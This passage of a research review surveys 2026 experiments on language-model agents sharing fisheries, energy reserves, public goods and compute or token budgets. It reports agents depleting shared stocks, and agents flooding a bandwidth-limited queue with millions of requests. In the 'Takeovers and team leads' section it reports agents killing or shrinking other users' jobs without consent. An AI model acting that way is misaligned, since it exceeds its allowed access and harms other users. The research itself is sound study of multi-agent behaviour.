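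Rehm then made fish scarcer. In one version, the lake's capacity shrank until it could supply only 32.5 units a round, though the earlier abundance made up for the shortfall over the whole run. All five agents survived in 2 of 40 runs. In a harsher version, the supply fell to 28 units, too little to feed everyone by fishing alone, and no group kept all five agents alive. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had a perfect score before fish became scarcer, lost the lake in every run of both versions.

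Rehm also replaced GovSim's measure of overuse, which counts a choice only if one agent takes more than the whole group's sustainable share. Five agents could each take 15 tons from a full lake and halve the stock without any of their choices counting as overuse. The 22 percent effect of removing talk is therefore hard to interpret, though the direction is plausible.

Scores from different versions of GovSim are not directly comparable. *Theory of Scene* (2026) removes both the discussion and the universalization hint, while *Social Priors* (2026) keeps the discussion but turns off the models' built-in reasoning.

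### Four agents and an energy reserve

In a study published in July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues varied scarcity more systematically and didn't let the agents talk. Four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 play households that generate some of their own electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of surplus by day and needs 10 kWh at night, so it is 2.75 kWh short even if it stores the whole surplus in its own battery. It can cover the shortfall by drawing on a shared reserve, switching off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand, or buying expensive power from the grid. It can also donate some of its surplus to the reserve.

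Each agent's goal in the prompt is to keep its own supply going for as long as the run lasts. The prompt has no instruction to cooperate, but it includes a warning that drawing the reserve down heavily lowers its future capacity "for everyone, including you". The agents can see the reserve but not what the others gave or took, and they aren't told that the run ends after 24 rounds.

The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and regrows logistically, so regrowth peaks at the starting level. Together, the four agents are short 11 kWh a night. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues vary the ratio of this demand to peak regrowth by changing how fast the reserve regrows. At a ratio of 0.8, the reserve can replace up to 13.75 kWh a day, more than the agents need. The maximum falls to 11 kWh at a ratio of 1.0, 10 kWh at 1.1 and about 9.2 kWh at 1.2.

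The reserve gap measures depletion. It is the average proportion by which the reserve ends the night below the level where it regrows fastest. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a night below that level, and a gap of 1 means it was empty every night. The table shows averages over ten runs. The last two columns, which I explain below, are calculations about hypothetical agents.

| Demand ÷ peak regrowth | GPT | Gemini | Grok | Impatient optimizers | Agents that request exactly what they lack |
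|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.132 | 0.241 | 0.355 | 0.356 | 0.36 |
| 1.2 | 0.394 | 0.455 | 0.576 | 0.582 | 0.58 |
| 1.2, with faster regrowth and higher demand | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.717 | 0.193 | 0.72 |

All three models preserved the reserve at ratios up to 1 and depleted it at higher ratios. In the main condition, with a ratio of 1.2, the reserve ran almost completely dry in 29 of 30 runs. This happened on average between rounds 14 and 20, depending on the model. An empty reserve doesn't regrow, so the agents then had to buy from the grid, and at least 93 percent of their grid purchases came in the second half of the run.

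At a ratio of 1.2, demand exceeds peak regrowth by about 1.8 kWh a night, so each agent needed to switch off only about half a kWh of its flexible demand per night to keep the reserve from running out. Over 24 rounds, that comes to just under 50 kWh for the group. Once the reserve is empty, the group is 11 kWh short every night, and its total shortfall passes that amount in five nights.

### Whether the agents were impatient

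Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compute two benchmarks to show that depletion was avoidable. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four agents to give the group the best service over time. In the second, called open access, each agent chooses the policy that is best for itself, given what the others do. Both benchmarks depend on the agents' patience, measured by a discount factor.

With a discount factor of 0.95, both the planner's policy and the self-interested agents keep the gap at zero for every ratio in the main series, so selfishness alone doesn't explain the depletion. With a factor of 0.90, service ten rounds ahead counts only 35 percent as much as service now, and the self-interested agents deplete the reserve about as much as Grok did. GPT and Gemini match factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore say the groups behave like "impatient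 optimisers".

They mean this as a description of the outcome, not a claim that the models contain a discount factor. They note that poor planning, misunderstanding regrowth or failing to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

I think a simpler rule fits Grok better. Under this rule, each agent doesn't optimize, but asks every night for exactly the energy it still lacks. Putting the rule into the study's equations gives the last column of the table, which matches Grok closely in all five conditions. The impatient optimizers match Grok in four conditions but are far off in the fifth, where they would have preserved most of the reserve. At a ratio of 1.2, the simple rule also empties the reserve in round 14, almost exactly when it ran out in Grok's runs.

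Preserving the reserve at ratios up to 1 is not evidence of foresight, because agents that ignore the reserve also preserve it when their needs are this small. The simulation doesn't let anyone request more than they lack that night, so the agents had little opportunity to be greedy. GPT and Gemini depleted the reserve less than the rule predicts, so they held back somewhat or donated, but not enough to preserve it.

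More reasoning helped only Gemini. At a ratio of 1.2, its gap fell from 0.455 to 0.102 with high reasoning effort, while GPT's and Grok's gaps hardly changed or got slightly worse.

### Hundreds of agents with strategies written in advance

Running a model in every round is too expensive for very large groups. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had each model write its strategies once, describing each in words and then translating it into a short program that plays the whole game and can react to events.

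Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies per game under a collective instruction, such as "be altruistic", and another 512 under a selfish one. The agents are anonymous, can't talk, and see only how many others cooperated in the last round.

The three games each last 20 rounds. The first is a public goods game. The second is a collective risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the players contribute. The third is a common-pool game, in which players share a stock and choose between restrained extraction and intensive extraction, which takes twice as much. If everyone is restrained, they take half the stock each round and it grows back completely, but if everyone extracts intensively, they destroy it in one round.

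A single user that extracts intensively doubles its catch for that round whatever the group size. If the stock starts full, this lowers the next round's stock by 16 percent in a group of four but by less than 1 percent in a group of 64. As in the Indiana game, each user has less reason to hold back in a larger group.

Willis and colleagues scored each group's total earnings from 0 percent (the worst possible) to 100 percent (the best). In the common-pool game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four for any mix of selfish and collective instructions. In groups of 64, they reached only about 50 percent even when every strategy was collective. Claude's and GPT's collective strategies did well together at every size up to 256, but groups with a selfish majority did worse as they grew.

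The last experiment adds selection among 512 simulated users, each starting with one of the models and one of the two attitudes. After playing several games, users compare their earnings with those of another user chosen at random and are more likely to copy someone who earned more. The table shows the result after 2,000 generations.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Score |
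|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% |
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |

Selfish instructions took over in large groups because a selfish user earns more than the cooperative users in the same group. In small groups, chance sometimes puts several cooperative users together, and they earn so much that others copy them.

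The high score for small groups in the common-pool game is also due in large part to Gemini. About 84 percent of users ended up with that model, split almost equally between selfish and collective attitudes, and even its selfish strategies preserve the stock well in groups of four. When Willis and colleagues made users more sensitive to differences in earnings, the share with collective instructions fell, but the score in this game rose because more users adopted Gemini. Selection among strategies can therefore help a commons if the successful ones happen to be restrained, which they were not in the large groups.

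These results describe where imitation leads under fixed rules. They aren't a forecast for real assistants, because real users may stay with a familiar product and a developer can change a model that causes trouble. The setup also doesn't allow for agreements between strategies.

### Prompts, copies and small models

Small changes in a prompt's wording can have large effects on how agents behave. In Willis and colleagues' common-pool game, all three models, when told to be "collective", produced strategies closer to the selfish ones than to those they produced when told to be "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial". In a test by Rehm, agents voted on a rule that would remove them from an overstretched fishery. They accepted it 91 percent of the time after a sentence about duty to the community and 2.5 percent of the time after one about self-interest.

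The energy study used only one prompt, which includes an instruction to limit the demand that agents switch off. An agent that follows this instruction one night at a time will draw on the reserve instead. I would want to see the experiment repeated without that instruction before concluding much about how the models weigh the future.

Familiarity with the textbook problem could bias the results in either direction. A model that recognizes a commons dilemma may follow Ostrom's lessons, or it may play the selfish equilibrium taught in game theory courses. Willis and colleagues made recognition likely by giving their models formal game descriptions and naming the public goods game. GovSim offers a partial check because its three scenarios have the same arithmetic. If recognizing the dilemma were enough to sustain the resource, models should do well on the pasture, which is Hardin's own example.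 GPT-4-turbo sustained the fishery every time but never the pasture, though Claude-3 Opus did slightly better on the pasture.

GovSim and the energy study are both limited by using identical copies of a model as agents. Copies tend to reason alike, so they may settle on equal shares without any agreement, or all make the same mistake at once. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim's agents also have the same roles and extraction rights. Real users of a commons often differ in both.

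Using copies of the same model also makes the samples less informative than their size suggests. GPT-5.4 Mini had the same catch in all five of Rehm's abundant runs, and Grok's reserve gap at a ratio of 1.1 varied by only about 0.001 between runs. Ten nearly identical runs show that a model is consistent under one prompt, but they give little evidence of how it would behave under another. Willis and colleagues' design is better in this respect because it mixes many strategies and, in the selection experiment, different models.

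The 2026 studies mostly used small, cheap models, often with little reasoning, and none tested the strongest models available by the end of the year. In GovSim, larger models generally did better, and *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, a replication, found the same. Rehm's results only partly fit this pattern. Sonnet 4.5 did much better than the smaller Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano kept everyone alive more often than Sonnet did. A stronger model would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, which should help on a lake where restraint benefits the agent. Its behavior is harder to predict in a group of 64, where an agent that calculates correctly will find that taking more is better for itself.

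## Language-model agents that can punish one another

Researchers have let language-model agents fine one another in several experiments, with little visible benefit so far. In the two experiments that compare the same models with and without peer punishment, agents cooperated slightly less when they could punish one another. Both comparisons have flaws, and neither uses a resource that regrows.

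### A lake with fines and votes

Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had ten agents fish from a lake whose stock regrows logistically up to 300 fish. Each round, an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1 and catches fish in proportion to its effort and the stock. It has to eat a fixed amount, and it dies if its savings fall below zero. The prompt leaves out the formulas, so agents have to learn from their own results and from the other agents' efforts and payoffs, which they can see.

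After fishing, an agent can fine one villager. The prompt mentions a fee for doing so, but the published parameters set the fine at 10 and the fee at zero. If the language-model runs used those values, punishing cost nothing, so agents had no financial reason to leave it to others. The agents also propose and vote on a shared policy in ordinary language, such as a limit on effort. A run lasts up to 50 rounds but ends early if the stock collapses or any villager starves, so fining the wrong villager could end a run while the lake is still healthy.

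Gupta and colleagues first ran the simulation with simple programs that follow fixed rules. When they switched punishment off at round 15, these programs depleted the lake faster. They did not repeat that test with language models, which could punish in every condition. Instead, they removed the vote, the information about which villagers were doing well, or both. The table shows how long groups lasted on average across three models.

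| What agents had besides fines | Average survival (rounds) |
|---|---|
| Vote only | 27 |
| Vote and information about others' success | 23 |
| Information about others' success only | 18 |
| Neither | 16 |

(I calculated the second figure from the overall average, assuming equal numbers of runs.)

Groups that could fine but had no shared policy did worst. This fits the human experiments, in which fines did little until players had agreed on a limit. But a shared policy can improve harvesting even if nobody enforces it, and these runs can't show whether the policy helped directly or by making fines more effective. The benefit of voting depended on the model. With voting alone, groups of GPT-4o agents lasted 17 rounds, while groups running the other two models averaged 32.

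### Two groups sharing one pool

The clearest comparison for an extraction game comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. Ten agents in two groups of five share a pool of 100 tokens, and each takes between 0 and 10. The experimenters triple whatever is left and divide it equally, so an agent that takes x tokens earns:

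x + 3 × max(0, 100 − total taken) / 10

An agent that takes one more token gains 1 but lowers everyone's share of the remainder, including its own, by 0.3. This gives the agent a net gain of 0.7, while the ten agents together lose 2. If nobody takes anything, each earns 30, and if everybody takes 10, each earns 10. The game lasts five rounds, but the prompts describe no stock that carries over between rounds.

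In the version with sanctions, agents see what each player took and can then pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group. An agent who takes 10 tokens instead of none gains 7, so four sanctions are enough to cancel the gain. The four sanctions destroy 12 tokens in total, compared with the 20 lost when the agent took the 10, so fines are much more cost-effective here than in Kingsley's game. Agents cannot sanction the other group, but their own group still benefits from restraint because each token a member leaves in the pool costs 1 and returns 1.5 in total to the group's five members.

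Agents made little use of this opportunity. Across 41 downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, play was slightly further from the group optimum with sanctions than without. On a scale from 0 at the optimum to 1 at the Nash equilibrium, the regression-estimated difference was about 0.05, or roughly half a token more extracted per player. This measure covers only extraction, so any tokens that agents spent or lost on sanctions would make the net result worse.

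I wouldn't read much into the direction of such a small difference. Kumar and colleagues ran the plain game with groups of several sizes but the sanctioning version only with groups of five, and its printed instructions say that eight players share the pool instead of ten. It is safer to conclude that adding fines did not produce a large improvement, even though there was plenty of room for one, with less than 1 percent of play in the plain game coming close to the optimum. Some small models took nearly everything they could, while a few larger ones, including Llama 3.3 70B, took four or five tokens.

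Kumar and colleagues compare this with people, writing that peer sanctioning reduces human extraction by 30 to 60 percent. They cite Fehr and Gächter's 2000 paper, in which players contributed to a public good rather than extracting a resource. The extraction experiments described earlier found much smaller reductions, of about 7 percent in Cason and Gangadharan's commons game and 11 percent in Kingsley's. Those reductions are 21 and 45 percent of the extraction above the group optimum, but the paper's claim is about total extraction. The human benchmark for the models is therefore lower than the paper suggests.

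### Whether play predicts teamwork

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a language model's behavior in six games predicts how well it works in a team. Four teams of agents in turn prepared a dataset, built a model of it, evaluated the model and wrote a scientific report. They all paid for their tokens from one pool of credits. Another language model scored the reports from 0 to 1. The table shows how the scores changed when a language model took one standard deviation more in a game, holding its behavior in the other games and several measures of ability fixed.

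| Game in which the model took more | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pool, no sanctions | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be chance) |
| Common pool with sanctions | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Team production | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |

The team production game gives the most consistent result. Agents in this game draw on a shared pool to improve their own work, and models that drew more wrote worse reports by all three measures.

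The two common-pool games are harder to interpret. Models that took more despite the threat of fines wrote more complete reports, which is odd if taking less is a sign of a good teammate. Kumar and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to punishment matters more than the amount taken. Another explanation is that the regression has to estimate the games' separate effects from small differences between them, because the games are nearly the same and a model that takes a lot in one probably takes a lot in the other. When the researchers estimated the models' tendencies without using the report scores, the two large effects on quality shrank to +0.418 and −0.261.

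The credits may also have been too plentiful to create a dilemma. Budgets ranged from $0.50 to $10, and a larger budget had no detectable effect on any of the three scores. Play in these games predicts some features of a team's reports, but I wouldn't use the sanctioning game to choose agents for a tight shared budget.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

The contribution games show more about how agents use punishment. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts an experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which people could move between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running the same model play 15 rounds. Each has 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and the experimenters multiply each group's contributions by 1.6 and divide them among its members. Each agent also gets 20 more tokens, which members of the sanctioning group can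 spend to reward or punish one another. Each token spent gives another member 1 token or takes away 3.

A reward transfers one token between agents, while a punishment destroys four. Without punishment, agents would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. I used this formula to calculate the gross payoffs in the table. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

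| Model | Contribution | Chose sanctions | Free riders | Gross payoff | Net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 51.2 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 48.9 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 48.6 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 47.5 | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 46.6 | 41.5 |
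| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 45.6 | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 45.5 | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 43.2 | 39.8 |

The last five rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. They contributed less than the other models, and several often free-rode, though o3-mini at medium effort never did. The figures for o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort come from only one run each.

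The Llama agents contributed the most, but the GPT-4o agents earned the most because they almost never punished. The o3-mini agents at high reasoning effort contributed nearly as much as the GPT-4o agents but ended with fewer than the 40 tokens they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished.

People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward. No model exceeded 0.88, and Llama and DeepSeek-V3 gave about 20 rewards for every punishment. Llama's agents contributed about as much when a punishment removed only 1 token, or when it cost 3 tokens to impose. These were single runs, but they suggest that the threat of fines was not the main reason Llama's agents contributed. No condition required all agents to play without sanctions, so the experiment can't show how much sanctions added.

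### Fines that reduced contributions

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested peer punishment using the ten-round game that Herrmann and colleagues ran in 16 cities. ("Level-k" refers to how many steps ahead a player reasons about what others will do.) The agents played in groups of four and used models from the Qwen 2.5 family. The table gives the average contribution in the last round, out of 20 tokens, and how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed.

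| Parameters (billions) | No punishment | With punishment | Extra punishment per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

The models contributed less with punishment than without it at every size, by 0.3 to 2.3 tokens. In Teo's benchmark for people, punishment raised contributions by about twelve tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2. Part of the contrast arises because people's contributions collapse over ten rounds without punishment, while the models' do not. The benchmark is also a favorable case for punishment, which did not raise average contributions in Muscat or Athens in Herrmann and colleagues' study.

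Three of the models mostly punished the more generous agents, while the largest punished those that gave little. Revenge partly explained why people punished cooperators, but Teo found almost no sign of it among the models. The correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next was between −0.13 and 0.12. Two of the models also singled out generous agents in the first round, before anyone could have had a grievance.

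However, the agents may not have known they had been fined. In the prompts that Teo prints as exact copies, an agent deciding how much to contribute reads about past contributions and its own earnings, but nothing about punishment. The prompt for assigning punishment doesn't mention earlier fines either. If those prompts are complete, an agent didn't know it could be fined when it chose its contribution, and afterward it saw at most an unexplained drop in earnings. People would probably ignore fines under those conditions too. The players in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups, who usually gave more after a punishment, knew about the fines.

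The prompt's word for fines also affected contributions about as much as having fines at all. With the 14-billion-parameter model, final contributions ranged from 5.9 tokens when the prompt called fines "points" to 10.7 when it called them "punishment". No label was consistently best across the models, so much of this variation may be noise.

### Agents that write their own rules

Human groups did best with fines they had chosen themselves, but agents may not choose any. In *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026), six agents running GPT-OSS-120B could propose and vote on rules every ten rounds. In 30 runs across three environments, no agent proposed that members pay to punish one another. Agents did propose minimum contributions and a 5 percent penalty for falling short, but nobody had to impose the penalty. In DeCaro and colleagues' experiment with people, most of the unguided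 groups with an abusive start were also reluctant to choose fines.

An automated search for better rules in the contribution game produced a set that included peer punishment. The rules required agents to contribute everything and to spend 1 token punishing anyone who did not. Groups under these rules scored 0.47 on a measure combining wealth, survival and low spending on punishment, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own rules. The requirement to contribute everything could explain the whole difference, so the result is little evidence that punishment helped. When the experimenters changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the same rules produced the worst results of any condition.

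One mechanism in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) resembles fines, which the paper did not test. Before playing a one-round game such as the prisoner's dilemma, agents propose contracts that base payments on what each player does, then vote on which one to offer. A contract can require a defector to compensate the others. Unlike an ordinary fine, the payment stays within the group, and nobody has to decide afterward whether to punish.

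Six models played in every combination. With contracts, they achieved 80 percent of the possible gain from cooperation, compared with 7 percent without any such mechanism. They achieved 70 percent when a mediator chose for them, 59 percent when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and 23 to 32 percent when they could see how a new partner had treated others. Agents usually defected against partners who had just defected, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with those who had no record, so a reputation for cooperating brought little reward.

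### Why the results conflict

GPT-4o's behavior varied greatly with the setup. It never free-rode in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game, but it did so about 80 percent of the time in Tewolde and colleagues' public goods game without a mechanism. The first game lasted 15 rounds, let agents reward one another, and set no goal in the prompt. The second lasted a single round, and its prompt told each agent to maximize its own points. The threat of a fine could remove a selfish agent's reason to defect, but it would do little to change an agent that already contributes generously.

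The difference between reasoning models and others also looks less general than it did in early 2025, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran their experiment. Tewolde and colleagues tested more recent models, which nearly always defected without a mechanism to support cooperation, whether or not they used reasoning. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference between the two types. Model size seems to matter more. Larger models played closer to the group optimum in Kumar and colleagues' games, and only the largest clearly aimed punishment at low contributors in Teo's.

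The experiments also differed in what agents could learn about one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues changed the agents' labels every round, so an agent could punish a low contribution but not track a repeat offender. In Gupta and colleagues' lake experiment, villagers kept the same numbers throughout. Where punishment was the only sanction, models that might have rewarded others could only fine them or do nothing.

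Of the experiments that let agents punish one another, only Gupta and colleagues' used a stock that users can deplete, a lake of fish, and they never tested the language models without punishment. The agents in GovSim and in Willis and colleagues' study could also deplete their stock, but could not fine one another. None of these studies therefore shows whether language-model agents would punish overuse early enough to save a stock.

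## AI agents that share compute and API budgets

Agents that share compute rarely draw on a resource that regrows, as fish stocks do. Language models read and write text in small pieces called tokens, and providers usually bill by the token. The energy reserve that GPT, Gemini and Grok agents drained in an earlier experiment regrew fastest when it was half full, which rewarded restraint, but unspent tokens in a shared budget don't multiply.

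A rate limit caps how fast agents can use a resource, while a pool that refills daily gives them a new fixed stock each morning. A budget for a single night leaves less room for correction than either, because a fined agent has no next day on which to use less. A fine then helps only if agents expect it, or receive it, before the tokens run out.

Combining a stock and a flow in one system can worsen shortages of both. In the simulated computing cluster that Paliskara and colleagues built, users share a nightly token budget (the stock) and a cap on tokens per minute (the flow). When jobs exceed the cap, the scheduler interrupts some of them, discards their partial output, generates it again and bills for both attempts, so congestion also drains the budget.

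### Retries on a rate-limited service

Congestion can waste capacity even when agents have no budget to use up. Suppose ten agents share a service that can do 100 units of work a minute. Answering a request takes one unit, and rejecting one takes a tenth of a unit because the server still has to read it. Each agent has a long queue of equally useful requests, and the server picks at random from the requests it receives.

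| Requests one agent sends per minute | Requests each other agent sends | Answers the first agent gets | Answers each other agent gets | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 50 | 10 | 34.1 | 6.8 | 95.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 55.6 |
| 10 | 50 | 1.3 | 6.5 | 60 |
| 90 | 90 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 11.1 |

An agent that resends its requests until it reaches 50 a minute more than triples its answers if the others keep to 10. If all ten do this, each gets a little over half of what it had at the start, and an agent that cuts back alone does worse still. The Nash equilibrium is 90 requests each. The server then spends almost nine-tenths of its capacity on refusals and answers only 11 percent as many requests as it could. With twenty agents, the figure is below 6 percent. (If refusals cost the server nothing, retries would only change who gets the answers.)

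Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that checked the queue 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. These figures don't show how much capacity the system lost to the excess requests, since that depends on how many jobs it could have accepted.

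Anthropic attributes such failures partly to how similarly copies of a model behave. In another of its experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time gave their code branches the same name. A person who retries a request every few seconds does little harm when other people have different habits, but a thousand copies of one agent may all retry at the same moment.

### An overnight token budget

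The most detailed evidence on shared token budgets comes from *Worse Together*, published by Paliskara and colleagues in October 2026. In its API-key environment, between 4 and 16 researchers each ask for a queue of jobs, and the shared overnight budget is always too small to run every job. They show how important their jobs are only by mentioning deadlines and consequences. The score is the value of the finished jobs as a percentage of the best achievable value. The averages below cover 25 scenarios for Sonnet 5 and 22 for Opus 5, because the team excluded three of the Opus scenarios after API errors.

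| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinator serving every user | 64% | 32% |
| One agent per user, able to exchange messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, unable to exchange messages | 7% | 2% |

In one scenario, four researchers have queued 92 jobs that need 288 million tokens, and the budget is 100 million:

- Nadia needs 72 million tokens for 40 tests that will inform a launch decision on Monday.
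- Viktor needs 54 million for 10 experiments for a paper, of which the later ones matter less.
- Omar needs 72 million for 40 routine checks and is happy to drop as many as necessary.
- Rosa needs 90 million for a two-stage build that can wait until Friday.

A sensible plan would finish all of Nadia's tests and the first five of Viktor's experiments, using 99 million tokens. But all four researchers' jobs start automatically within the first 25 minutes. At their planned speeds, the jobs would use up the budget in a little over five hours, when most would be about a third done. Only finished jobs count toward the score, so if no agent intervenes, the night's work would score little or nothing.

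An agent that does nothing here leaves its user's jobs running, so it has to act to hold back, whereas an inactive agent in the GovSim fishery took no fish. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted at all fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen, so the larger teams had fewer active agents in total. For GPT-5.6-sol, the share fell from 82 to 25 percent. In nearly all the sixteen-agent runs with GPT-5.6-terra, no agent tried to act in the last third of the run.

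A regression links the lower scores of larger teams to low participation, late starts and especially tokens used on jobs that never finished. This is a correlation, but the numbers in Nadia's scenario show why unfinished work would matter so much.

Rivalry explains only part of the loss. A coordinator has no rivals, yet Opus 5 in that role missed 36 percent of the achievable value and Sonnet 5 missed 68 percent. Opus 5 teams missed 70 percent and Sonnet 5 teams missed 88 percent. Much of the apparent commons problem may be difficulty deciding which work to cut, which fines for overuse would do little to fix.

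The results were similar in a second environment, where four agents each wanted to get a software change tested and merged before a release, but there was too little testing time for all four. When a team merged any two of the changes, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49 percent of the time, compared with at least 97 percent under a coordinator. Once Opus 5 agents knew the release manager's order of priority, they did about as well as teams with a leader, which achieved 97 percent of the possible value. Sonnet 5 agents also needed an instruction to drop the last change. The poor results evidently came more from the lack of a shared ranking than from the lack of a reason to cooperate.

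### Takeovers and team leads

Some agents responded to the tight token budget by stopping other users' jobs. GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max agents killed or shrank a peer's job without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run and Opus 5 agents never did. (Another language model judged whether the peer had consented, and the researchers did not check its judgments against people's.)

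By the earlier definition, this is interference rather than peer sanctioning. The researchers classified takeovers by whether the owner had agreed to them or received notice, not by whether the owner had broken an agreement. The owner may not have chosen to use too much, since the jobs started on their own.

Runs with takeovers usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without them. This is plausible when agents have started far more work than the budget can cover, because stopping almost any job frees budget for the others. Perolat and colleagues' agents also preserved more apples when they could remove their rivals. But a user whose job disappears without warning has good reason to object, even if the group finishes more work as a result.

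A team lead achieved the same reduction in demand more openly. Paliskara and colleagues gave the Claude teams a lead with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, while in others it could only advise, though the users told their agents to follow its decisions. Teams with a lead did better than leaderless teams in every version and at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points.

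Leads instructed to rank jobs strictly by value per token even outperformed the coordinator in teams of four and eight, though not in teams of sixteen. The comparison somewhat favors the leads, because they were told to put tokens where they would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told to do its best for everyone. A coordinator with the leads' instructions might have done just as well.

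The success of the advisory leads is relevant to the debate over whether covenants work without swords. Agents followed the lead's allocation because their users had told them to, even though nobody could enforce it. This worked within one organization, where users have some reason to accept a common decision. A competitor's agent might have instructions to ignore the lead.

### Overloaded code hosts and flat-rate subscriptions

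Outside experiments, some of the clearest overuse of shared computing comes from crawlers, programs that download web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for language models. Crawlers don't necessarily make decisions as agents do, but their operators face the same incentives. Each operator gains from downloading more, while the website pays for the traffic and other visitors wait longer for pages to load.

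Crawlers have repeatedly disrupted SourceHut, a small company that hosts software projects. In January 2025, SourceHut (2025) reported a disruption that took 336.5 hours to resolve. Its staff had to work on defenses instead of new features or support emails. During another disruption in March, which lasted 168.5 hours, it blocked several cloud providers entirely, including Google and Microsoft, and asked legitimate users on those networks to write in for an exception. It eventually made browsers solve a small computing puzzle before loading a page, unless the visitor had logged in.

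That defense did not solve the problem. SourceHut (2026) reported in June that a botnet had got past its usual protections, and it temporarily disabled many pages to keep the service running. Kernel.org, which hosts the Linux kernel's code, has the same problem. Ryabitsev-Prime, one of its administrators, wrote that at any given moment he was probably working out how to deal with bots.

Flat-rate subscriptions create a milder version of the problem, because an extra request costs the subscriber nothing until they reach a limit. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using these subscriptions to power outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, whose agents can run around the clock. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that customers could still run such agents if they paid for what they used, and that heavy agent use can leave less capacity for everyday users.

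PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Subscription Shift Signals New AI Pricing Era* reports that people were using a $200 monthly plan to run $1,000 to $5,000 worth of agent work. Anthropic had already tightened its limits at busy times and expected the change to affect up to 7 percent of users.

Part of this is an ordinary pricing problem, since Anthropic would lose money on such customers even with spare capacity. Competition also affects what a provider can charge them. Anthropic planned to give subscribers a separate monthly credit for agent use from June 15, 2026, but paused the plan shortly before that date, as The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reports.

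### Quotas and prices

A quota solves the problem in the retry example. If the service accepts only 10 requests a minute from each agent, and can reject the rest without using any capacity, all 100 units of capacity go to useful answers. Quotas do much worse when jobs differ in size and importance. If Nadia, Viktor, Omar and Rosa each got 25 million tokens, Nadia could finish 13 of her 40 tests, Omar 13 of his routine checks, and Viktor four experiments. Rosa could use her whole share without finishing her build, which she didn't need until Friday.

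*Teaming Up with AI* identifies another kind of waste. When an agent reaches its limit mid-task, the tokens it has already used produce nothing. The chapter describes an alternative that Hamri and Talgam-Cohen tested for a project with several stages. A language model estimates how much quality each stage would gain from more money, and a conventional algorithm then divides the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting the model divide the budget itself, and the advantage grew as the budget became tighter. However, the stages all belonged to one project, so no user had a reason to exaggerate the estimates.

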